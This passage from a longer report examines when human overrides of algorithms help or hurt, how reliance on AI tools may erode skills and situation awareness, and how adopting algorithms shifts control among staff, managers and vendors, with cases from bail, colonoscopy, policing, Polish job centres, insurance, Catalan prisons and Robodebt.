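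The average hides a big difference between two situations. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
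| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone was right in 73 of every 100 cases in both tasks. Involving people lowered that number by four on the reviews and raised it by 17, to 90, on the birds. People alone got 81 of every 100 birds right, so averaging their answers with the AI's can't explain the combined result. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This guess is plausible and fits the skilled bail judges, but the pooled data don't test it directly.

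Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it performs better than their staff, and that is when staff overrides tend to do harm.

The type of task mattered as well. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance.

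In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their 2024 review. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and the AI had divided the work. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect from them.

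The 2026 figures call for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The figure of 0.35 is based on only the 171 comparisons that measured the AI on its own, a small part of the data. Still, it is in the same direction as the result of the earlier review, which people carried out by hand on different experiments.

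### Why people pick the wrong cases

One explanation is that people can't tell how accurate the algorithm is, or how accurate they are themselves. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) paid online workers to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would default. Some workers also saw a risk score, presented in several ways. The score made their predictions more accurate in almost every version, but they couldn't judge its accuracy or their own, and they relied on it about as heavily when it was wrong as when it was right.

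Race affected how people used the scores. When a score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have predicted, it moved their predictions 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white ones, according to the researchers' summary, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020). People were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool or the screeners' overrides had widened racial gaps.

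Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an organisation brings in an algorithm to correct people's judgement and then asks the same people to correct the algorithm. Their participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so the warning applies less strongly to trained staff. But trained staff also struggle. When Agarwal and co-authors gave professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions, the radiologists were no more likely on average to decide correctly unless they also had contextual information, according to Angelova and colleagues.

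Another explanation is a habit of averaging that Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong have described. People tend to choose a forecast between their own and the algorithm's, and they give the algorithm about the same weight each time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a planner and an algorithm both forecast a shop's weekly sales of a drink. The algorithm always forecasts 100, and the planner always forecasts 160. One week in five, there is a festival nearby that the algorithm's data leave out, and the shop sells 160. In the other weeks, the planner's forecast is only a hunch, and the shop sells 100.

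| What the planner does | Error in a festival week | Error in other weeks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own estimate | 0 | 60 | 48 |
| Averages the two, forecasting 130 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows the algorithm | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Overrides only in festival weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who averages her sales forecast with the algorithm's does better than she would alone but worse than the algorithm would alone. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews found this pattern. She adjusts the algorithm's forecast too little when she knows about a festival and too much when she doesn't. Averaging can still help. If one forecast is 90, the other is 120 and sales turn out to be 105, the average is better than either. Her mistake is using the same weight every week. To do better, she has to know whether the algorithm has already accounted for the festival.

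A study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, gives a reason to doubt that people make better overrides when they can see how an algorithm works. Tapestry's staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* reports that for half of these decisions, staff had advice from a simple formula, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, they had advice from a learned model that they couldn't easily inspect, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

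Staff accepted the opaque learned model's advice more often than the simple formula's. When the formula recommended something surprising, they tried to work out why, came up with a story about what had gone wrong, and overruled it. They couldn't do this with the learned model, but they knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. Where the formula and the model performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

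The opaque algorithm also used more data than the readable one, and colleagues had helped develop it, so staff may have had good reasons to trust it. The study therefore doesn't show that opacity by itself improves decisions, but it does show that people can understand a formula and still be wrong about when it fails.

The Tapestry staff also got better sales results from the algorithm they were less able to question, the learned model. But they had less of the knowledge needed to control it, and would have had trouble noticing if it had developed a fault.

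### Short trials and long use

Most of these experiments observe people for a short time, but a radiologist or a judge may use the same algorithm for years. They may learn where it goes wrong, which would raise h and lower f. They may also stop checking, or tire of its alerts and dismiss them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

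One proposal splits an algorithm's effect in two. The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses it. The habituation effect is the difference, on the same day, between a person who has used it all along and one who is using it for the first time. Suppose doctors get 80% of diagnoses right without an algorithm, 86% when they first use it and 82% after six months of use. The immediate effect is +6 percentage points and the habituation effect is −4, so the lasting gain is 2 points, although a one-day trial would have shown a gain of 6.

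Many trials switch the algorithm on for some of a doctor's cases and off for others. Wang and Baiocchi show with simulations that this design can give misleading results, because a doctor who has used the algorithm on earlier cases may behave differently on later ones. They recommend turning the algorithm on and off at different times for different people. Their paper is about methods and doesn't report how habits change in any real workplace, so the pooled results above are not a reliable forecast of how people will override algorithms after years of practice.

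### Should people keep the final say?

According to the bail study, the city could reduce misconduct by letting the algorithm decide, but it would lose the benefit of the judges who outperform the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits everyone, and that courts might teach most judges to copy the best ones, or limit the discretion of the worst. But their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best and worst, so a city that acted on them could easily restrict the wrong judges. Employers can also keep override rates low for everyone, which a later section covers.

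People may want the final say for reasons other than accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which users knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over an algorithm's output. The law may also require a person to decide, or the algorithm's goal may leave out something that matters, as the child-welfare score did. An experiment that measures only accuracy does not account for these reasons.

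Giving a person the final say can also protect against faults in the algorithm, but it can do more harm than good overall if the faults are brief. The loan officer described earlier overrides 40% of the algorithm's errors and 5% of its correct decisions. In ordinary weeks, when the algorithm gets 2% of cases wrong, her overrides add a net 41 errors per 1,000 cases. When a fault raises the error rate to 30%, they remove a net 85. If she overrides at the same rates all year, she does more good than harm only if the fault lasts for at least about a third of the year.

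She would do far better to leave the algorithm alone in ordinary weeks and override it during the fault, if she could tell that the fault had begun.

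## Does long use weaken the ability to step in?

A loan officer who has left a good algorithm alone for months may no longer be able to step in when it develops a fault. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes this problem in process plants, where a computer keeps the plant running steadily and an operator takes over if something goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

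Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She has little to do while the plant runs normally. When she takes over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so she needs more skill than average.

An operator who monitors an automated plant gets less practice at controlling it. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a computer may perform like a beginner. The expert's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later staff would never acquire.

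Operators get less practice at stepping in as a system becomes more reliable. If a plant's computer fails once a month and five operators share the shifts equally, each of them handles a failure about every five months. If it fails once every two years, each can expect to handle one about every ten years.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It is close to what researchers now call situation awareness, which means knowing what state a system is in, what that state means and what will probably happen next. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no time to build up this knowledge.

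People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer watch a display well if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

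Her premise about hard cases does not always hold, because a case that an algorithm gets wrong may be easy for a person. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could find the correct records on another screen, and any loan officer who opened a file would question an income twelve times too high. Knight Capital fits her argument much better, since its staff had only minutes to deal with an unfamiliar fault in its router.

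### Good reasons to rely on a system

Operators who rarely check an algorithm may be showing automation bias, or they may be making a sensible choice. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and each bad loan costs the bank €2,000. Checking a file costs €15 of a loan officer's time and catches half of the model's errors. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €10, which is less than it costs, so the officer is right to skip it. If a fault raises the error rate to 4%, a check saves €40 on average and is worth doing. An officer who has seen signs of the fault and still doesn't check is showing automation bias.

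Loss of situation awareness is a separate problem from automation bias. A loan officer can distrust the model and still know little about the loans the bank is making if she hasn't opened a file since spring.

Sensible reliance can also weaken the skill that makes checking worthwhile, because the officer loses the practice that each check would have given her. The calculation leaves this out. If a year without practice means she now catches only a tenth of the errors, a check during the fault saves just 0.04 × 0.1 × €2,000 = €8. It is then sensible for her to skip the check even though the model is failing, because she catches too few errors for it to be worth her time.

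### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the system in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

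These were not beginners. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study is much weaker on what caused the fall. After the AI system arrived, the centres switched it on or off at random by day, which allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI in the later period, but not between the earlier and later periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown this. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

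On days when the AI system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate. Doctors may have lost skill that the system only partly made up for, but busier clinics could also explain the drop. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if some of those initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so it is also unclear how much harm patients suffered.

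Even if the AI system caused the fall, three months is a short time for decades of skill to disappear. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI system. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer's help. These experiments are closer to Bainbridge's point about watching than to her point about fading skills. A later section covers how attention falls over a long run of approval prompts from AI agents.

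### Doctors who kept improving

Taishi Okumura and co-authors followed doctors for much longer, three years, and saw no decline, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). They studied 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept getting better at examinations done without AI. The other doctors showed no significant change.

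An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long use does not deskill endoscopists. That seems too strong, because the study took place at a single centre, did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and had the system's developers on its team. The better doctors might also have improved through three more years of practice, regardless of the AI. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a steady loss of skill.

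AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) reports that such training improves trainees' later examinations, but the comparison included only six doctors.

Doctors in both the Polish study and Okumura's kept doing some examinations without AI, so neither study can show what happens to a doctor who uses it for every patient. That doctor's position would be closer to the plant operator's.

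### Programmers who don't know their own code

Bainbridge's concern that later staff will never acquire the skills is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to write two features with a Python library they had never used. Some had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

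The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The researchers think the group without AI learned from making more errors and having to fix them alone.

Random assignment makes it likely that access to the assistant lowered the scores. But the quiz came right after a task of at most 35 minutes, so the experiment shows that people learned less in one session, and cannot show that long use wears away skills they already have. Results also varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

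| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
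| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Participants chose these approaches themselves, and the groups are tiny. Asking questions may help people learn, or quick learners may ask more questions.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program they have just made. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

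All of the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started with better code but did little better at extending it. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent's users did worse. The adjusted result is less reliable than the comprehension result because the agent had affected the starting code, so students with equally good code may have differed in other ways.

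The students' problem looks more like poor situation awareness than lost skill. The two groups had similar scores on a programming quiz beforehand, but the students who used the agent understood less about the program they were working on than those who used the chatbot. Careful review may only partly close this gap. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But the careful reviewers had known more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The agent's users recognised that they understood less, but still preferred working with it.

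Other evidence is more reassuring. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which a code generator did not harm learning among 69 children and teenagers. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson (2026) watched five advanced students extend a large program with AI and five without, and saw every kind of problem-solving behaviour in both groups. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they stepped through code less and lost track more often of what it was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs, so they may be keeping up some of the practice that supervision requires.

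### Which skills does stepping in require?

People can give up some skills without losing control. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand, then began leaving it to compilers, which translate more readable code into machine instructions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) recounts that checking each instruction became less practical, so people turned to mathematical proofs and standard tests. Few programmers today could do a compiler's work by hand, and they have little reason to.

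In comments the Science Media Centre published about the Polish study, one expert imagined someone making a similar point about colonoscopy by asking "who cares if more cancer is identified". The expert replied that a biased AI system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised.

Someone could supervise the system without a doctor's skill at spotting adenomas. A clinic could notice from its records that detection had fallen, and anyone with the authority could switch the system off. But the clinic would then need doctors who could examine patients without it. Manual skill matters most where the work has to continue after the algorithm stops, as in flying a plane. It matters less in lending, which a bank can suspend for a day. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown, which doesn't depend on the operator's skill.

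Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman who never had the manual skill. With no formal training in software, she used AI agents to build and run a healthcare practice's systems for notes, scheduling and payroll. She tried new features in a private copy, approved every release and kept the agents away from live data. This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page functioned properly.

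She had more trouble with problems she couldn't see. Some monitors checked that the steps in a backup had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never run and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows a 95% pass rate, although only 76% of all the checks passed.

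Bainbridge had asked who would notice a broken alarm. This operator began recreating faults on purpose to see whether her tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She didn't need to read code for this, but she did need to know what each test measured, and she had learned much of that by dealing with failures. This is one person's account of arrangements she helped design, and it does not establish that her system was secure.

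Organisations can also schedule practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

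Whether scheduled practice preserves skill in colonoscopy is still uncertain. The Polish doctors had regular days without AI and their unaided detection fell anyway, though AI may not have been the cause. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling. If the difference between AI days and other days in Poland reflects what the system adds, doctors who practise without it also miss adenomas in about three more patients per hundred.

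## Who gains control when an organisation adopts an algorithm?

When an operator loses control over decisions, someone else often gains it, such as her managers, the vendor, or colleagues who explain the algorithm's output to everyone else. Sometimes nobody gains it, because each group assumes that another is in charge.

### Dutch officers who replaced the forecasts

The Dutch police built a model, the Crime Anticipation System, that forecasts where and when burglaries and other common crimes are likely. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of its use at a city police station. The station's intelligence officers were low-status staff who had mostly looked things up in databases until the station gave them the job of turning the model's map into advice. Police managers used this advice to decide where to send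 patrols.

At first the officers copied every forecast into a long list. One officer assumed that the managers knew the reasons for the forecasts, but the managers didn't, and they tended to ignore the lists. The data scientists who had built the model worked in another building and expected the officers to find the causes themselves. For a while, nobody involved could explain why a patrol should go to one street rather than another.

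The officers asked for a tool that would show the reasons for each forecast, and one said that even the top three would help. The data scientists answered that the model was too complex and sent a list of its variables. This was surprising because the model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of its 47 inputs by a weight and adds the results. A programmer could have listed the three largest terms for any forecast. Such a list can mislead when inputs overlap, but it would have helped the officers see whether a forecast came mainly from past burglaries, which might call for patrols, or from the area's wealth, which might call for better locks.

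Without that tool, the officers relied on police records and their own judgement. They cut the list from an average of 28 time periods and 56 places to five time periods and two places, deleted forecasts that made no sense to them, and added possible suspects. The managers liked the shorter advice and invited the officers to their meetings. When burglaries fell by 47% in a year, the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, though the fall may have had other causes.

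Eventually the officers based their advice on a spreadsheet tool that analysed past reports, and used the model at most as a check. The head of their department told them to keep these choices from the managers, who continued to follow the advice without noticing the change.

The officers gained control because they stood between two groups that rarely spoke to each other. The managers could still reject any recommendation, but they no longer knew what they were approving. Waardenburg and colleagues did not test whether the officers' advice was more accurate than the model's, so policing may have got better or worse.

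### A Polish ministry and its job centres

In Poland, the national government gained control. Job centres had answered to local authorities since 2000, so the labour ministry could not simply tell them whom to help. In 2014 the ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for most kinds of help, including training and subsidised jobs, while those in profile III could get very little.

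The program gave points for the answers to 24 questions, eight taken from existing records and 16 filled in by a counsellor during an interview. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the ministry set the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 the ministry changed these targets to 70% and 15% without consulting parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

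The ministry did not fully control the results either. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 33% of unemployed people ended up in profile III and only 2% in profile I. But the ministry had far more influence than a counsellor, who could change one person's profile but not the formula. The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ruled in 2016 that this was public information. Counsellors were also supposed to hide the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

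Counsellors changed the recommended profile in less than 4% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it. In a government evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. These figures make it hard to read the low override rate as approval of the program, though counsellors could dislike it and still agree with most of its results.

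The rate also misses some disagreement. Counsellors sometimes chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. For example, a counsellor who thought a man needed training might record that he was willing to move for work, which could lower his score enough to put him in profile II. The official figures would then count her as agreeing with the program.

### Small rules that move control

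Polish counsellors had to justify their decision only if they disagreed with the program. This rule made disagreeing more work than agreeing, though it seems reasonable to expect public bodies to explain unusual decisions.

Suppose a counsellor sees 50 people a week and disagrees with the program about ten of them. Justifying each override takes 15 minutes, and she has half an hour to spare, so she overrides two profiles. The override rate is then 4%, although she disagrees in 20% of cases. If her manager gives her another hour, she can override six, and the rate rises to 12% without any change in her opinions.

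Asking her to justify every decision would remove the imbalance but take twelve and a half hours a week. A manager could instead ask for reasons in a small random sample of the cases where she agreed.

Default settings have a similar effect. If the recommended profile applies unless she changes it, a case she had no time to consider will appear in the figures as one she accepted.

Fear of blame can also lead staff to follow a program's recommendations. Suppose the counsellor is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong, so overriding it is the better choice for the client. If her manager investigates mistakes only when someone has overruled the program, she has a 30% chance of being investigated if she overrides it and none if she agrees. The bail judges described in an earlier section may have followed lenient recommendations more readily for a similar reason.

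Managers can therefore take over much of an operator's control without forbidding overrides. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of influence on the Polish counsellors' oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A better screen would change only the technology.

### A reported target in US care insurance

Managers at one US company reportedly went further and told staff how closely they had to follow an algorithm's predictions. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, then tightened it to 1%.

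Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applies to the total of 1,000 days, she can allow only ten extra days. One patient with a serious infection could use up all ten. The case manager may be free to disagree with any single prediction, but she will miss her target if she disagrees with many of them.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and calls it a guide for planning care. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who did not appeal may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill to appeal, so 90% is not a reliable estimate of the program's error rate.

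In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had said in its insurance documents that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the families' allegations were true.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance business had refused 22.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. These figures don't show how much of the increase was due to nH Predict. The evidence for the target is STAT's reporting, and the claim that the program displaced doctors remains an allegation.

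If the reports are right, case managers lost control to whoever set the target and maintained the predictions. naviHealth also worked for other insurers, including Humana. An insurer that buys both the predictions and the staff who apply them from one vendor may have trouble judging either. Vendors of coding agents can gain control in a similar way, as a later section explains.

### What 95% agreement means in Catalan prisons

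Prison staff in Catalonia use a statistical tool called RisCanvi when they consider prisoners for leave or parole. They interview prisoners every six months, or more often if needed, and enter up to 43 risk factors. The tool rates the risk of outcomes such as another violent crime as low, medium or high. About 100 staff members, called validators, decide whether to accept its ratings. An official said the validators agreed with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

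This is an official's estimate of how often the two matched. The Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, concludes that staff seem mostly to accept the ratings by default. But the two would match just as often if staff had chosen the same ratings on their own.

RisCanvi's accuracy can look good or terrible depending on which published figure is used. In a 2014 study, it had rated 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

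Both results can be true because few prisoners reoffended. Suppose 110 out of 1,000 do. RisCanvi flags 85 of them, but also 383 of the 890 who do not reoffend, so 82% of the 468 flags are false alarms. The tool still separates higher risks from lower ones, since about 18% of the flagged prisoners reoffend, compared with 5% of the others. A validator who agrees with its ratings therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake.

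Eticas gives a third figure, 42.7%, for the share of flagged prisoners who did not reoffend. It seems to have confused this with the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, for which 42.7% would fit the 2014 results.

Some evidence supports trusting the ratings. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. He is not entirely independent, since he worked with one of its creators on Portela, Castillo and colleagues' *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024). According to a less favourable audit, reported by Euronews (2024), the calculations were opaque and frontline staff were confused about how the final risk was determined. Staff who don't understand a rating will find it harder to notice when it is wrong.

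Because validators accept most of the algorithm's ratings, whoever sets the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk has a lot of influence. The prison department has already adjusted them to reduce false alarms. If a new cut-off moves 200 prisoners from medium to low and validators still accept 95% of the ratings, the change alters about 190 final ratings. Validators may disagree more often in borderline cases, so the real number could be lower.

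The 95% figure also does not cover prisoners who have no current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so validators had no current rating to accept or reject.

### How to tell a good tool from silenced staff

An organisation can find out why its staff rarely override an algorithm, but it needs more than the override rate.

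| What to collect | If the tool is good | If rules suppress disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own ratings, made before they see the output | They mostly match it | They differ much more often than staff override |
| Override rates after randomly chosen offices drop the justification rule | Little change | A clear rise |
| Outcomes of cases where staff disagreed but let the output stand | The tool was usually right | Staff were often right |
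| Responses to a few outputs that an auditor has made wrong on purpose | Staff correct the obvious errors | Staff let them through |

Suppose two offices each override 4% of a tool's outputs. Staff's own ratings differ from the tool's in 5% of cases at the first office and 25% at the second. Staff at the second office therefore accept the tool's rating in 21% of cases despite disagreeing with it. Whether that is a problem depends on who was right, since an earlier section showed that many overrides make results worse.

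Testing people with deliberate errors requires safeguards so that the errors don't harm anyone. A software fault in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident, and the county's screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. In Catalonia, validators see the rating before they decide, so their agreement rate cannot show what they would have chosen without it.

### Blame without power

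An operator who rarely overrides an algorithm can be formally responsible for decisions she barely influences. According to AlgorithmWatch, judges in Catalonia treat the prison administration, not the RisCanvi algorithm, as the decision-maker.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

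In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to be supervising the car, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its operators poorly. The company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

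The idea only partly fits the crash. Uber chose to have one person, Vasquez, watch a car that rarely needed her, a task people are known to do badly, and she alone faced criminal punishment. But she could steer and brake, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had more power than the word "zone" suggests, although Uber's choices made it harder to use. A loan officer who must sign refusals she cannot change would be a clearer example.

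The Dutch intelligence officers influenced where patrols went, but the managers thought the advice came from an algorithm, so the officers were unlikely to face questions about their own judgement.

### Robodebt

Saying that an algorithm has taken control can also protect the people who designed it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation, later known as Robodebt, to claim that people had received too much welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

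Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation spread her total earnings of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appeared to have A$13,000 of undeclared income during her months on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

Staff had previously checked such mismatches by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the government largely left it to people to prove they owed nothing. It claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

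The calculation was easy to understand and worked as designed. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that raising debts this way would be unlawful without new legislation. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless said that no new law was needed. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging, but the government did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question, and it continued the scheme until late 2019.

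Senior officials had the power to stop Robodebt and, because they had been warned what was wrong with it, much of the knowledge they needed to control it. They used that power to defend the scheme, so a more transparent algorithm would have made little difference. Staff who once checked records lost some of their control to these officials, and people who received repayment demands had to disprove debts that the government had never properly established.

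### Workers who push back

Workers do not always give up control easily. In a 2020 review of research on algorithms at work, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin found that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, but that workers resist by ignoring recommendations, manipulating the data or making private arrangements with clients. Some also organise or go to court. The Polish counsellors who adjusted their answers and the Dutch officers who replaced the forecasts fit this account.

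Small acts of resistance to an algorithm may help its owner more than they threaten the owner's control. *The Making of the “Good Bad” Job* (2024) draws on Lindsey Cameron's seven-year study of ride-hailing drivers, who constantly made small choices about whether to follow the app or work around it. These choices made them feel skilful and helped keep them working, while the company still set the terms.

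Hidden resistance can also keep an organisation from learning what it needs to know to fix an algorithm. When a Polish counsellor changed an answer to get someone into training, she may have helped that person, but she also added one more false answer and one more accepted recommendation to the ministry's records. The Dutch managers did not know that their staff had stopped relying on the forecasting model, so they could not have known to ask for a better one.

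Open challenges did more to change the Polish system. A watchdog, the Panoptykon Foundation, went to court and obtained the scoring formula. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the system's use of personal data lacked a proper legal basis. The government withdrew the system in 2019.

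## Do the controls given to users change what an algorithm does?

Workers can often get round an algorithm because they enter its data or carry out its decisions. But viewers of a video feed have only the buttons and settings the platform provides. They can't easily tell whether these work, because they never see the feed they would have had without using them.

### One click among many signals

A recommender picks videos by predicting what a user is likely to watch next, mostly from what she has done before. A click on "Not interested" is one more piece of evidence, and it may affect the predictions little compared with months of viewing.

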